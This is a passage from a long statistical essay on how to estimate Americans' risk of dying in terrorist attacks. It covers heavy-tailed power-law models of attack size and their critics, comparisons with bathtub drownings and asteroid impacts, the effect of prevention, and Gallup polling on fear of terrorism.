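An American's risk of dying in a terrorist attack has been about 1 in 4 million a year since 1975, but that figure depends heavily on the 9/11 attacks, which killed 83% of the people on Nowrasteh's list. Nowrasteh points out that they were nearly 18 times as deadly as the next deadliest attack, the Oklahoma City bombing. Terrorists killed an average of 70 people a year over the 51 years, or 12 a year without 9/11. One further attack ten times the size of 9/11 would have raised the average to about 650.

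The most serious statistical objection to low estimates of victim risk is that past averages may be a poor guide to the future if one attack can multiply them by six and a larger one could multiply them again.

### Choosing when to start counting

In Slate Star Codex's *Terrorists vs. Chairs*, Scott Alexander criticised a Washington Post article that compared deaths from terrorism with deaths from falling televisions and furniture. The article counted from 9/11 onwards but left out the attacks themselves. Alexander notes that a count starting on 12 September 2001 gives five to ten terrorism deaths a year, while one starting on 10 September gives 200. Similarly, a count of earthquake deaths in Haiti that started on 13 January 2010 would leave out the roughly 100,000 people killed the day before, and would make furniture look deadlier there than earthquakes.

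Averages over a fixed number of years have the same flaw. Until September 2026, 9/11 added 119 deaths a year to any 25-year average of American terrorism deaths. Then the attack fell outside the 25 years, and the average dropped sharply although the danger had not changed.

Alexander is right that averages should include rare, large attacks, but including them doesn't always reverse the comparison. In *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, Mueller and Stewart count eight American terrorism deaths a year for 2002–2016 and 74 a year for 1970–2016, so including 9/11 multiplies the figure by about nine. In 2011, 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs, almost six times the higher figure. Terrorism would kill as many people only if an attack the size of 9/11 happened about every seven years. Alexander thinks people probably overestimate terrorism even with 9/11 included.

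His argument is harder to answer when he applies it to attacks that haven't happened yet. If terrorists stole a nuclear weapon once a century and killed three million people with it, they would kill 30,000 people a year on average. Even if the chance of such an attack were only 1 in 7,000 each year, the average would match the bathtub deaths.

Expert forecasts of nuclear terrorism have been poor. Mueller and Stewart quote the political scientist Graham Allison, who in 2004 thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion in the 19 years since would be about 1.4%.

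But we can't tell from the record that the risk is below 1 in 7,000. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 1 in 27 a year. The difficulty of the task is better evidence and a good reason to think the chance is small, though we can't calculate a number from it. Mueller and Stewart write that terrorists would have to obtain guarded material, staff a machine shop with skilled scientists and move an untested bomb into place, all without attracting attention.

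### How heavy tails work

Deaths per terrorist attack have a heavy tail, which means that very large attacks are rare but common enough to dominate the total number of deaths. Height, by contrast, has a light tail. Nobody in a stadium is ten times as tall as anyone else, and the tallest person barely affects the crowd's average height.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They found that attacks with at least ten deaths fit a power law, a curve on which the probability of a size *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. The exponent α was about 2.4. For an attack that kills at least ten people,

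P(at least *x* deaths) = (*x* ÷ 10)^(1 − α) = (*x* ÷ 10)^(−1.4)

so attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 25 times as rare. There were 994 attacks with ten or more deaths. The table compares the number of larger attacks that the formula predicts among them with the number in the data, including 9/11.

| Deaths | Predicted attacks | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 104 | 103 |
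| More than 100 | 40 | 34 |
| More than 1,000 | 1.6 | 1 |
| At least 2,749 (the toll in New York on 9/11) | 0.4 | 1 |

An exponent of 2.4 implies a finite mean. Attacks ten times as deadly are 25 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds only 40% as many deaths as the step below. The mean for attacks with at least ten deaths is 35. The variance, which measures how widely sizes spread around the mean, is infinite because it depends on the square of the size. Each step multiplies the square by 100 and divides the number of attacks by 25, so it adds four times as much as the step below.

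In practice, averages from such data are unstable and usually too low, because most records are too short to include the largest events. With this exponent, the 4% of these attacks that kill at least 100 people account for 40% of deaths in the long run, and attacks at least as large as 9/11 account for about 11%.

For international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard estimated an exponent of about 1.93. An exponent below 2 implies an infinite mean, so the average keeps rising as the record gets longer. The true mean must be finite because the world's population is, but a short record is a poor guide to it. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average death toll of wars is at least three times the average in the historical record. Terrorism isn't war, but tripling the American risk of 1 in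 4 million gives about 1 in 1.3 million, still lower than the risk from bathtubs.

### Estimating the chance of another 9/11

Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether 9/11 was a freak event or the kind of attack that the rest of the record would lead one to expect. They removed it from the data, which left a truck bombing that killed about 500 people in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007 as the largest attack. They then used a bootstrap, a method that measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from the original data:

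1. Draw as many attacks as the data contain, at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some attacks appear several times in the new sample and others not at all.
2. Find the number of deaths above which a power law fits the sample best, and estimate the exponent for attacks above that threshold.
3. Use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that at least one of the attacks above the threshold would kill 2,749 people or more.
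4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average of the results is the estimate, and the range that contains the middle 90% of them is the interval.

A short version of step 3 uses the exponent of 2.4. The chance that an attack with ten or more deaths kills at least 2,749 people is (274.9)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. With 994 such attacks, the chance that at least one kills that many is 1 − e^(−994 ÷ 2,600), or about 32%.

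Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with two other heavy-tailed curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, because these fit the data about as well as a power law. Both fall off faster than a power law at very large sizes.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
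| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Their central estimates of the chance ranged from 11% to 35%, which they concluded was too high to call 9/11 a statistical outlier. The intervals around those estimates run from 6% to 67%.

The figures also cover the whole world. For economically developed countries, where about 5% of the attacks happened, the estimate was 3% when the threshold was itself estimated and 23% when it was set at ten deaths. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) found too little data on the United States and Britain for this kind of analysis.

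### Criticisms of the estimate

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the paper with six comments, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. The power law is a special case of this curve, which can also have a light tail. Their estimate depended almost entirely on which attacks they counted as large:

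| Attacks included | Number of attacks | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | practically zero |

They compared predicting large attacks from data on small ones to predicting tropical storms from data on thunderstorms. If planning an attack like 9/11 is a different activity from throwing a grenade into a café, data on hundreds of grenade attacks are of little use for predicting the next 9/11.

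Mohler (2013) found a similar weakness in the estimate for bombings. Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of a 9/11-sized bombing in the 40 years at 37%, but their curve fitted the largest 40 to 50 bombings badly. Fitting a separate curve to those with more than 80 deaths cut the chance to about 4%. Mohler also calculated that the original curve gave a 1 in 20 chance that the largest attack in the period would kill more than 12,000 people. He doubted that attackers with knives or guns could kill on that scale. Schoenberg (2013) suggested that a curve with a faster cut-off, sometimes used for earthquakes, might make 9/11 an outlier after all.

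Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A 90% interval should contain that answer 90% of the time. In two of their six tests, the intervals contained it only 64% and 71% of the time, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

The method also assumes that attacks are independent and that the process producing them never changes. Gill (2013) objected that home-grown terrorism in Western Europe had declined sharply after the demise of groups such as the Provisional IRA, while terrorism had emerged elsewhere, and that the data leave out cancelled and foiled attacks. White (2013) illustrated the problem of changing rates with assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864, going by the record so far, would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902, going by the previous 40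 years, would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard argued that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only one of these curves with a proposed mechanism that could produce it. They also warned that a flexible curve fitted to a few dozen attacks can reflect chance rather than a real pattern. They added that statisticians have no settled way to compare curves fitted to samples of different sizes, and they didn't regard their own study as definitive.

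Newer methods partly address the objection about change over time. In *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, Ross and Markwick (2026) let each large event temporarily raise the chance of another, and let the typical size differ between clusters of events. On four real data sets, their model predicted data held back from the fitting better than simpler versions did. Such a model can adapt to a wave of attacks, but it can't make up for the lack of data on attacks as large as 9/11.

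The criticisms make the 11% to 35% range look too precise. Reich and Porter's near-zero estimate is no more reliable, because it is based on 33 attacks and assigns almost no probability to an event that had already happened.

### How the forecast looks now

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11 anywhere in the world from 2012 to 2021. That chance depended mostly on how many deadly attacks there would be.

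| Scenario | Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Status quo | 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| Pessimistic | 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |

No single attack on the usual lists killed 2,749 or more people in those years. Islamic State's massacres of Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014 killed thousands, but most counts list them as many separate events or as part of a war. Schoenberg had warned that it can be very hard to decide where one event ends and the next begins, and whether the forecast came true depends on that decision.

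If the massacres don't count as one attack, the quiet decade is only weak evidence against the power law. In the status quo scenario, which Mohler's separate forecast favoured, the chance of no such attack was 54% under the power law. If 9/11 was a freak event that could never recur, the chance was 100%, which is less than twice as high. The evidence against the power law is stronger if the true number of attacks was closer to the pessimistic scenario.

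The later attack by Hamas and its allies on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, is evidence in the other direction. Under the status quo scenario, the power law predicts about two attacks of that size per decade. Under Reich and Porter's curve for attacks with more than 100 deaths, only about one such attack in a million would kill 1,200. Some people would classify 7 October as an act of war, but anyone who counts it as terrorism should largely discard that version of the curve. Their version for attacks with more than 50 deaths, which put the chance of a 9/11 at 1%, is compatible with an attack the size of 7 October.

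The number of attacks has since fallen, and worldwide terrorism in 2025 was at its lowest in ten years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge*. By Clauset and Woodard's reasoning, fewer attacks also make a very large one less likely, although the rise in Western deaths is less reassuring for readers in Europe or America.

### What a heavy tail adds to the risk

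The power law also gives a rough answer to the objection about averages. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill at least 2,749 people kill about 9,600 on average (2,749 × 1.4 ÷ 0.4). At the 1968–2007 frequency, one would happen about every 105 years, for a long-run average of 92 deaths a year worldwide. If all of these attacks happened in the United States, adding the 12 deaths a year from smaller attacks would give 104 deaths a year, about a quarter of the number of people who drown in bathtubs.

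The result is very sensitive to the exponent. The exponent was near 2.2 in about 15% of Clauset and Woodard's bootstrap samples, and at that value the same calculation gives about 485 deaths a year from attacks at least the size of 9/11, more than the bathtub figure. Few people would expect all such attacks to happen in one country. If a quarter of them happened in the United States, the figure would be about 120. So the heavy tail could plausibly raise an American's risk to several times the post-9/11 average, or in the worst case close to the risk from bathtubs. Reaching the risk from traffic, which kills more than 30,000 Americans a year, would take something like Alexander's nuclear attack.

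Mueller and Stewart are less worried by uneven death tolls. In BloombergQuint's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is*, Justin Fox called it a mistake to compare yearly deaths. They reply that tornado deaths can vary twentyfold from year to year without preventing sensible analysis. But terrorism in the United States killed more than 370 times as many people in 2001 as in an average year from 2002 to 2016, and 2001 is the only such year on record.

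Mueller argued in 2004 that extreme events are often "aberrations, rather than harbingers". He noted that nobody had repeated the 1982 poisoning of Tylenol capsules or the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway on a larger scale. He admitted that the First World War, the worst war of its type up to then, was not the last. The examples are a good reason not to expect another 9/11 soon, but a heavy-tailed distribution also produces long gaps between its largest events.

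### Whether prevention explains the low numbers

Another objection is that terrorism kills few people because governments work hard to stop it. Bathtub drownings aren't planned, and nobody spends billions of dollars to prevent them. Former vice president Dick Cheney said in 2009 that security measures had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives.

Mueller and Stewart examined 124 plots by Islamist extremists to attack the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 in some form. Ten of these were fatal, and they killed about six people a year. Police and the FBI stopped the other 97 plots. Mueller and Stewart judge that most of those plotters were naive and disorganised, and estimate that without the arrests, attacks might have killed 12 or perhaps 18 people a year.

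Their estimate can be checked without judging anybody's competence. If all 124 plots had gone ahead and been as deadly as the 27, they would have killed 6 × 124 ÷ 27, or about 28 people a year, which is well above 18 but only a fifteenth of the number who drown in bathtubs. The CSIS figures for 2013 to 2019, with 27 attacks and 46 foiled plots, imply a smaller multiple. Police therefore probably prevent more attacks than happen, but ordinary attacks would still not be a large risk without that work.

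The check fails for plots that could have killed a very large number of people. In 2006 British police broke up a plot to destroy several transatlantic airliners with liquid bombs. Mueller and Stewart say that police had the plot under surveillance and that its design was probably flawed. If it had killed 1,500 people, it would have added more than 90 deaths a year to the average for the whole period. Multiplying by the average toll of successful attacks can't account for such a case, because a heavy tail makes that average unreliable.

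Officials often say they have stopped other plots that they must keep secret. In reply, Mueller and Stewart cite the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest, who asked for examples, even in general terms, and received none. They also cite Sageman, who had security clearance and said he had seen no significant plot that the government had disrupted and kept secret. Since officials have strong reasons to publicise successes, this is fairly good evidence that few such plots exist.

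Deterrence is harder to measure. Mueller and Stewart accept that security has pushed terrorists away from airports and military bases, but they point out that shopping malls and crowds remain easy targets, so if many capable people wanted to attack, more would have done so. This argument is strong for small attacks, which need little beyond a gun or a car, but much weaker for large ones, because security may remove the few targets and materials that make a mass killing possible. A reader of Alexander's post noted that if officials had refused the right visa applications, 9/11 might never have happened, and nobody would know that they had prevented it.

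Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their data include only attacks that happened, so their probabilities assume that governments keep preventing attacks about as well as before. A government that stopped guarding nuclear material could not rely on those probabilities.

Prevention matters less for judging a neighbour, because Sageman's rate already counts plotters whom the police caught.

### The size of attacks and the number of attackers

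A heavy tail in deaths doesn't imply a heavy tail in the number of killers. By the Cato Institute's count, 22 of the 208 killers carried out the two attacks that caused 88% of American terrorism deaths.

Suppose that once a century in the invented country, 20 members of the minority carry out a joint attack that kills 10,000 people. This adds an average of 100 deaths a year to the ten caused by the minority's lone attackers, so the victim risk from the minority's attackers becomes 11 times as high. It also adds an average of 0.2 attackers a year to the usual two, which raises the offending rate from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

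Large plots may need many helpers, so the calculation should allow for them. With 200 conspirators instead of 20, the offending rate would be 2 in a million, and the other 999,998 would still have no part in any attack that year.

The government of that country could reasonably spend a lot of money to prevent the large attack. Mueller and Stewart cite an assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security that valued a life at $7.5 million and suggested doubling this for deaths from terrorism. A measure that halved the chance of the attack would save an average of 50 lives a year, worth $375 million a year, or $750 million with the doubling. But the attack would give the woman in Perth almost no additional reason to keep her son out of the neighbour's yard, because it hardly changes the chance that any one member is involved.

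Many measures against mass killing don't require judging people by their religion. Guards on nuclear material, for example, stop thieves of any faith. The statistician David Banks, whom Mueller quotes, thought another 9/11-style hijacking almost impossible because pilots would no longer give up control and passengers would fight.

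## The comparison with asteroid strikes

For twenty years, writers who think people fear terrorism too much have said that it is about as likely as an asteroid to kill an American. The comparison goes back to a short memo the astronomer Alan Harris wrote for the political scientist John Mueller.

### Harris's sums

In *Harris on Terrorism and Asteroid Risks*, Harris began with the US State Department's figures on international terrorism. From 1997 to 2004, it killed an average of about 1,000 people a year worldwide, including the victims of 9/11. He took a world population of 6 billion and a life of 80 years, so the lifetime risk was

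(1,000 × 80) ÷ 6 billion = 1 in 75,000

He rounded this to 1 in 80,000. Without 9/11 the average was about 600 deaths a year and the risk about 1 in 120,000.

For asteroids, Harris used a NASA report he had helped to write, which estimated a long-run average of 1,300 deaths a year. The same calculation gives a risk of about 1 in 60,000. By then, astronomers had found the asteroids responsible for about half of this risk and established that none would hit the Earth in the next century or so, so he lowered the figure to about 1 in 100,000. Since the asteroid estimate could be several times too high or too low, he concluded that the two risks were in the same range and that an actuary should charge about the same premium for either. The only difference he mentioned was that the insurer would pay a small amount for terrorism every year but would not survive an asteroid strike to pay claims.

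The arithmetic is right, but it gives the risk for the average inhabitant of the world. Mueller described 1 in 80,000 as the risk for any "resident of the globe" in an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, but as the risk for an American in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* (2006), published in *Foreign Affairs* at about the same time.

Harris's method gives a very different answer for Americans. The 9/11 hijackers killed 2,979 people in a country of about 285 million. Spread over Harris's eight years, that is 372 deaths a year, and

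(372 × 80) ÷ 285 million = about 1 in 9,600

This is eight times the risk that Mueller quoted. If Harris had counted only the five years before 9/11 or the five years after it, the answer would have been zero, because international terrorists killed nobody inside the United States in either period. Eight years is far too short a period for estimating the risk in one country. The worldwide figure is steadier, since 9/11 accounts for less than half of the deaths it is based on.

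### How the asteroid risk fell

The asteroid figure has changed much more than the terrorism figure since astronomers first calculated it. In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison compared the risk of dying in an asteroid or comet impact with other causes of death in the United States. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* gives their estimate as a lifetime risk of 1 in 40,000, compared with 1 in 30,000 for floods. It counts a lifetime as a century, so the risk over 80 years would be 1 in 50,000.

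Nearly all of this risk comes from events that nobody has ever seen. Petzold (2019), in *Murder by Rifle vs. Death by Meteor*, reproduces a table from an article that Harris published in 2006:

| How often an impact of this size happens | Average deaths | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 years | 25,000 | 25 |
| Every 10,000 years | 2 million | 200 |
| Every 2 million years | 1–2 billion | 1,000 |
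| Every 100 million years | everyone | 65 |

(Petzold's copy has "1–2 million" in the third row, but only billions fit the last column.) The total is 1,290 deaths a year, of which 1,065 (83%) come from the two kinds of impact that would be global catastrophes. Most victims of such an impact would die of its after-effects. According to ATLAS's *The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, dust and smoke from an asteroid one to two kilometres wide could ruin harvests for several years, and these secondary effects would kill a hundred times as many people as the impact itself.

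Because the risk is concentrated in a few very large objects, astronomers can remove most of it by finding them. Until they find an asteroid, the best estimate of its danger is the average for asteroids of its size. Once they have tracked its orbit, they can calculate its path for the next century, and the estimated chance of a collision almost always falls to practically zero, although the asteroid's path has not changed. In Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*, Harris used round numbers to show the effect. An impact that kills a billion people once in a million years causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and surveys had removed about 90% of that risk, leaving about 100 deaths a year.

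The table shows the successive estimates, all converted to an 80-year lifetime. The death figures in the first and fifth rows are calculated from the published risk.

| Estimate | Deaths a year worldwide | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman and Morrison, 1994 | about 1,400 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Harris, 2006, before allowing for asteroids already found | 1,290 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Harris's memo, with half the risk removed | 650 | about 1 in 100,000 |
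| NASA's 2003 forecast for 2008 | 150 | 1 in 560,000 |
| Harris, as reported in 2008 | about 120 | 1 in 700,000 |
| National Research Council, 2010 | 91 | 1 in 950,000 |

The NASA forecast and the Council's figure are in a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the astronomer Phil Plait reported Harris's 1 in 700,000 in Slate. Petzold couldn't tell where Harris's number came from. It is almost certainly the old calculation with most of the large asteroids removed, because it implies about 120 deaths a year, which is between NASA's forecast and the Council's estimate.

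The risk has probably fallen further since 2010. According to Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth*, astronomers have found about 962 asteroids at least a kilometre wide, roughly 95% of those that pass near the Earth, and a recent study found no threat from them for at least 1,000 years. Smaller asteroids are much harder to find. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) estimates that astronomers have found only 26% to 34% of those wider than about 100 metres. Chapman (2004) expected objects 70 to 600 metres wide to account for nearly half of the remaining danger once the search for the largest was complete.

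### The chance of a hit and the chance of a death

The asteroid figure that people now quote most often measures something else. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated how often an asteroid wider than 140 metres hits the Earth. Six undergraduates generated 5 million imaginary asteroids that matched the known population, and used a NASA orbit calculator to follow each one for 150 years. Three of them hit the Earth, so the yearly chance for a single asteroid is

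3 ÷ (5 million × 150) = 4 in a billion

About 22,800 real asteroids are that large. Multiplying gives a 0.0091% chance each year that one of them hits Earth, or about one impact every 11,000 years. Over 71 years, the average human lifetime worldwide, the chance is about 1 in 155.

Three hits are very few, so the 95% Poisson interval is wide, from about one impact in 3,700 years to one in 53,000. Two other recent estimates that the paper reviews, from 2021 and 2024, are both about one in 25,000 years, which would make the lifetime chance 1 in 350. Nugent and colleagues point out that no asteroid found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Counting only the undiscovered ones would cut their estimate roughly in half.

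Whichever estimate is best, it is the chance that an asteroid hits somewhere on Earth. Nugent and colleagues say so clearly, and they don't convert it into a risk of death because an impact could kill nobody or nearly everybody. But they compare it with the chance that lightning strikes a particular person, and a reader can easily miss that one chance is for the whole planet and the other is for one person. In the invented country, with four lone attackers in a typical year, the chance of at least one deadly attack somewhere is about 98% a year, while the chance that an attacker kills a given resident is 1 in 5 million.

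Several news outlets overlooked that the paper's result is not a personal risk. Gizmodo's headline, *Very Important Study Calculates Your Chance of Being Killed by an Asteroid*, presented it as one. Gizmodo also reported that an asteroid impact is more likely to kill you than catching rabies. The paper's rabies figure is five deaths among the 800,000 Americans who seek treatment for an animal bite each year, almost none of whom catch the disease.

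Others converted the figure to deaths by adding an assumption. Briefly's *How will you die?* gives a person's risk as 1 in 156,000, "assuming that an impact will kill one in 1,000 people". Asianet Newsable lists the same number without the assumption and concludes that an asteroid is more likely to kill you than lightning (1 in 163,000). The assumption implies about 8 million deaths per impact, or an average of 740 a year, eight times the National Research Council's estimate of 91. At 91 deaths a year, the risk over 71 years is about 1 in 1.1 million, and lightning is more than six times as likely to kill an American.

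### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two risks must use the same unit, period and population for both, and compare deaths with deaths. Even professional risk analysts break these rules.

Mueller wrote in Cato Unbound that al Qaeda and similar groups had killed about 900 people outside war zones in the five years since 9/11, while more than 1,500 had drowned in American bathtubs. The first number covers the whole world and the second only the United States, which has a twentieth of the world's people. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 33 million from these groups and about 1 in 860,000 from bathtubs. Bathtubs were therefore roughly 40 times as deadly per person, a much larger gap than the raw counts Mueller used to make his argument.

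*The same period.* Petzold examined a claim by gun advocates that a meteor is more likely to kill an American than a murderer with a rifle is. They had compared Harris's 1 in 700,000, which is for a lifetime, with a rifle murder rate of 1 in a million, which is for a year. If *p* is the yearly risk, the risk over 80 years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^80, or about 80 × *p* when *p* is small

which gives 1 in 12,500 for rifles, over 50 times the asteroid risk.

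Petzold then made his own mistake by counting the rarity of impacts twice. He argued that a once-in-100-million-year impact will almost certainly not happen in anyone's lifetime, so he multiplied each entry in Harris's column of yearly deaths by 80 years divided by the interval between impacts. This brought the asteroid risk down to 1 in 20 million. But Harris had already divided by the interval to get yearly deaths. An impact that kills everyone has an 80 in 100 million chance, or 1 in 1.25 million, of happening during an 80-year life, so the risk from that row of the table alone is greater than Petzold's total for all the rows.

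A comparison of two risks should use the same population for both, and Mueller broke this rule by applying a world average to Americans. Harris noted that both risks vary by region. At the time, terrorism was most dangerous in the Middle East, while asteroids are most dangerous on coasts exposed to tsunamis.

Even experts disagree about which deaths to count. The National Research Council's 2010 report, *Defending Planet Earth*, listed 91 asteroid deaths a year beside other causes, from sharks (three to seven) to tobacco (5 million). Boslough (2010) wrote a dissent in the report because the committee had removed the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change. Scientific American reported that Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the committee, disliked mixing actual statistics with numbers based on assumptions, and that another member, Michael A'Hearn, would have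 limited the list to discrete events with identifiable victims. Boslough replied that the asteroid figure would fail that test too, since about half of those deaths would come from starvation, exposure and violence after a global catastrophe.

Boslough has the better argument about consistency. But Shapiro's objection also applies to Harris's comparison, which sets a count of terrorism deaths against an asteroid figure from a model of what impacts would do. Such a comparison can be reasonable if the reader knows which figure is counted and which is modeled.

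### The comparison for an American today

The Cato Institute's count of terrorism deaths on American soil from 1975 to 2025 gives a better estimate of an American's risk of being killed by a terrorist than the eight years Harris uses. The table compares that estimate with the asteroid risk before the surveys (1 in 60,000) and with the National Research Council's figure (1 in 950,000).

| Terrorist attacks included | Lifetime risk of death | Compared with asteroids before the surveys | Compared with asteroids in 2010 |
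|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 50,000 | 1.2 times | 19 times |
| All but 9/11 and Oklahoma City | about 1 in 400,000 | 0.14 times | 2.3 times |
| Islamist attacks other than 9/11 | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.05 times | 0.7 times |

An American today is about 19 times as likely to die in a terrorist attack as in an asteroid impact, or slightly less likely, depending on which attacks count. The old claim was about right when Mueller made it, if the terrorism figure includes all attacks and the asteroid figure ignores the results of asteroid surveys. It is no longer right on that basis, mostly because astronomers have found the large asteroids. In 2006 Harris estimated that the two risks were about equal. Two years later, Plait used Harris's new asteroid figure to write that an asteroid was slightly more likely to kill a person than a terrorist was. That can be true for an American only if the terrorism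 count starts after 9/11. Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Immense Fear Over a Limited Threat to Americans*, put the terrorism risk since 2001 at 1 in 110 million a year, or 1 in 1.4 million over a lifetime.

Leaving out 9/11 while keeping the largest asteroids is unfair. Global catastrophes cause 83% of asteroid deaths in Harris's table, and 9/11 coincidentally caused the same share of the deaths in Cato's count. Removing both leaves an asteroid risk of about 1 in 340,000 and a terrorism risk of about 1 in 300,000, which are still close, as they were with everything included. Removing only 9/11 makes terrorism look about a fifth as dangerous as asteroids.

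A stricter version of the same rule, excluding every event that kills at least as many people as 9/11, would leave no asteroid risk, because even the smallest impact in Harris's table kills 25,000 people on average. Scott Alexander made the point in Slate Star Codex with an example in which a giant asteroid strikes every ten million years and kills a billion people. Asteroids would then kill an average of 100 people a year, although none has ever killed anyone. It makes little sense to accept that average while excluding a real attack as an outlier.

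Ernest Sternberg, a professor of urban planning at the University at Buffalo, rejected the comparison for the opposite reason. In *Take the Risk Seriously*, published in The New York Sun, he called the asteroid statistic "baloney" because no asteroid had killed anybody in 1,000 years. But Harris estimated that only about one in five of the smallest impacts in his table kills anyone, which is one deadly impact in 5,000 years, so 1,000 years without a death would be expected. Sternberg also argued that nobody should feel safe from nuclear missiles or engineered germs just because they hadn't yet killed any Americans, and the same reasoning is an argument against dismissing the asteroid statistic.

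### Attackers adapt, and asteroids don't

Past averages are a better guide to asteroid strikes than to terrorism. In 1958 the astronomer Ernst Öpik estimated that an asteroid of roughly 140 metres hits the Earth about once in 22,000 years, and the estimates from 2021 and 2024 are about once in 25,000. The rate of terrorism changes much faster. Kurzman's yearly count of Muslim Americans involved in violent extremism, for example, fell by more than 90% between 2015 and 2020. Astronomers can also calculate a particular asteroid's orbit and rule out an impact for a century, but nobody can similarly rule out future violence by a particular person.

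Unlike asteroids, attackers also choose their victims, so neither the national average risk of an attack nor the risk of an asteroid strike shows that a targeted person's fear is excessive.

In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 150 metres wide and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 33 minutes. An asteroid on course for the Earth would not change direction again to get round such a defence, but terrorists might switch to another target. Guarding a building may therefore make it safer without making the country safer. Mueller himself used this argument in Cato Unbound against guarding individual landmarks. If the Washington Monument becomes too hard to attack, he wrote, terrorists could pick the Space Needle in Seattle, where they would probably kill more people. Veronique de Rugy, a budget expert who replied to his essay, compared such protection to the Maginot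 Line, the French fortifications that the German army went round in 1940.

Terrorists could also become more capable, whereas asteroids can't become more dangerous on any timescale that matters. To show how low the risk is, Mueller calculated that even a 9/11-sized attack every three months for five years would kill only one American in 5,000. His arithmetic is correct, but that is a risk of 1 in 25,000 a year. Mueller elsewhere puts the yearly risk of homicide at 1 in 22,000, so such a campaign would nearly double an American's chance of being killed by another person.

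A low risk also doesn't settle how much to spend on reducing it. The astronomers who calculate the risk of an asteroid strike mostly want governments to spend money on it, though people usually cite asteroids as too unlikely to bother about. Harris called his 2006 article "Chicken Little was right!", and Plait wrote that a way to prevent human extinction was worth a few billion dollars. The 2022 test cost $324.5 million, about a dollar for each American. By the time of the Cato Unbound debate, according to de Rugy, Congress had appropriated nearly $271.5 billion for homeland security since 9/11. Chapman and Harris had already complained about such priorities, in an article that Mueller quotes in *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005). They thought that terrorism deserved exceptional attention only if future attacks might destroy American society. They asked who believed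 that, and many readers wrote in to say they did.

Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, replied to Mueller that such statistics should at most persuade individuals to go about their lives without terror, and that they don't show the government should turn its attention elsewhere. He is right that these are separate questions, but his conclusion that the government should do everything it reasonably can leaves open what is reasonable. The comparison can help a little in deciding that. If two dangers kill the same number of people on average and the government spends hundreds of times as much on one, it should at least have to explain why.

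## Why fear does not follow the numbers

Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults in August how worried they were that they or someone in their family would become a victim of terrorism. Eleven percent were very worried and 26% somewhat worried. According to Cato Institute figures for 2023 to 2025, terrorists killed about 1 in 19 million Americans a year. At that rate, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 240,000.

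Comparing those numbers directly exaggerates the gap somewhat. The question covers a whole family, and for ten relatives the lifetime risk is about 1 in 24,000, or 1 in 5,000 at the average rate since 1975, which includes 9/11. Victims also include people who are injured but survive. People who call themselves somewhat worried haven't given a probability, and may only mean that they think about the possibility in airports.

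The question doesn't name a group either. 5% of white adults were very worried, compared with 19% of other adults, some of whom probably had white supremacists in mind. So the poll measures fear of terrorism in general, and fear of Muslims is only one part of that.

### How worry has moved since 1995

| Poll | Very or somewhat worried | Shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | 42% | A bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City |
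| April 2000 | 24% | |
| 11 September 2001 | 58% | The 9/11 attacks |
| 5–6 October 2001 | 59% | |
| 26–27 November 2001 | 35% | |
| 7–9 February 2003 | 48% | The government raised its terrorism alert to orange |
| 17–19 February 2003 | 36% | |
| July 2005 | 47% | Suicide bombers killed 52 people in London |
| June 2015 | 49% | Islamic State was constantly in the news |
| December 2015 | 51% | Two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino |
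| August 2021 | 36% | |
| August 2026 | 37% | |

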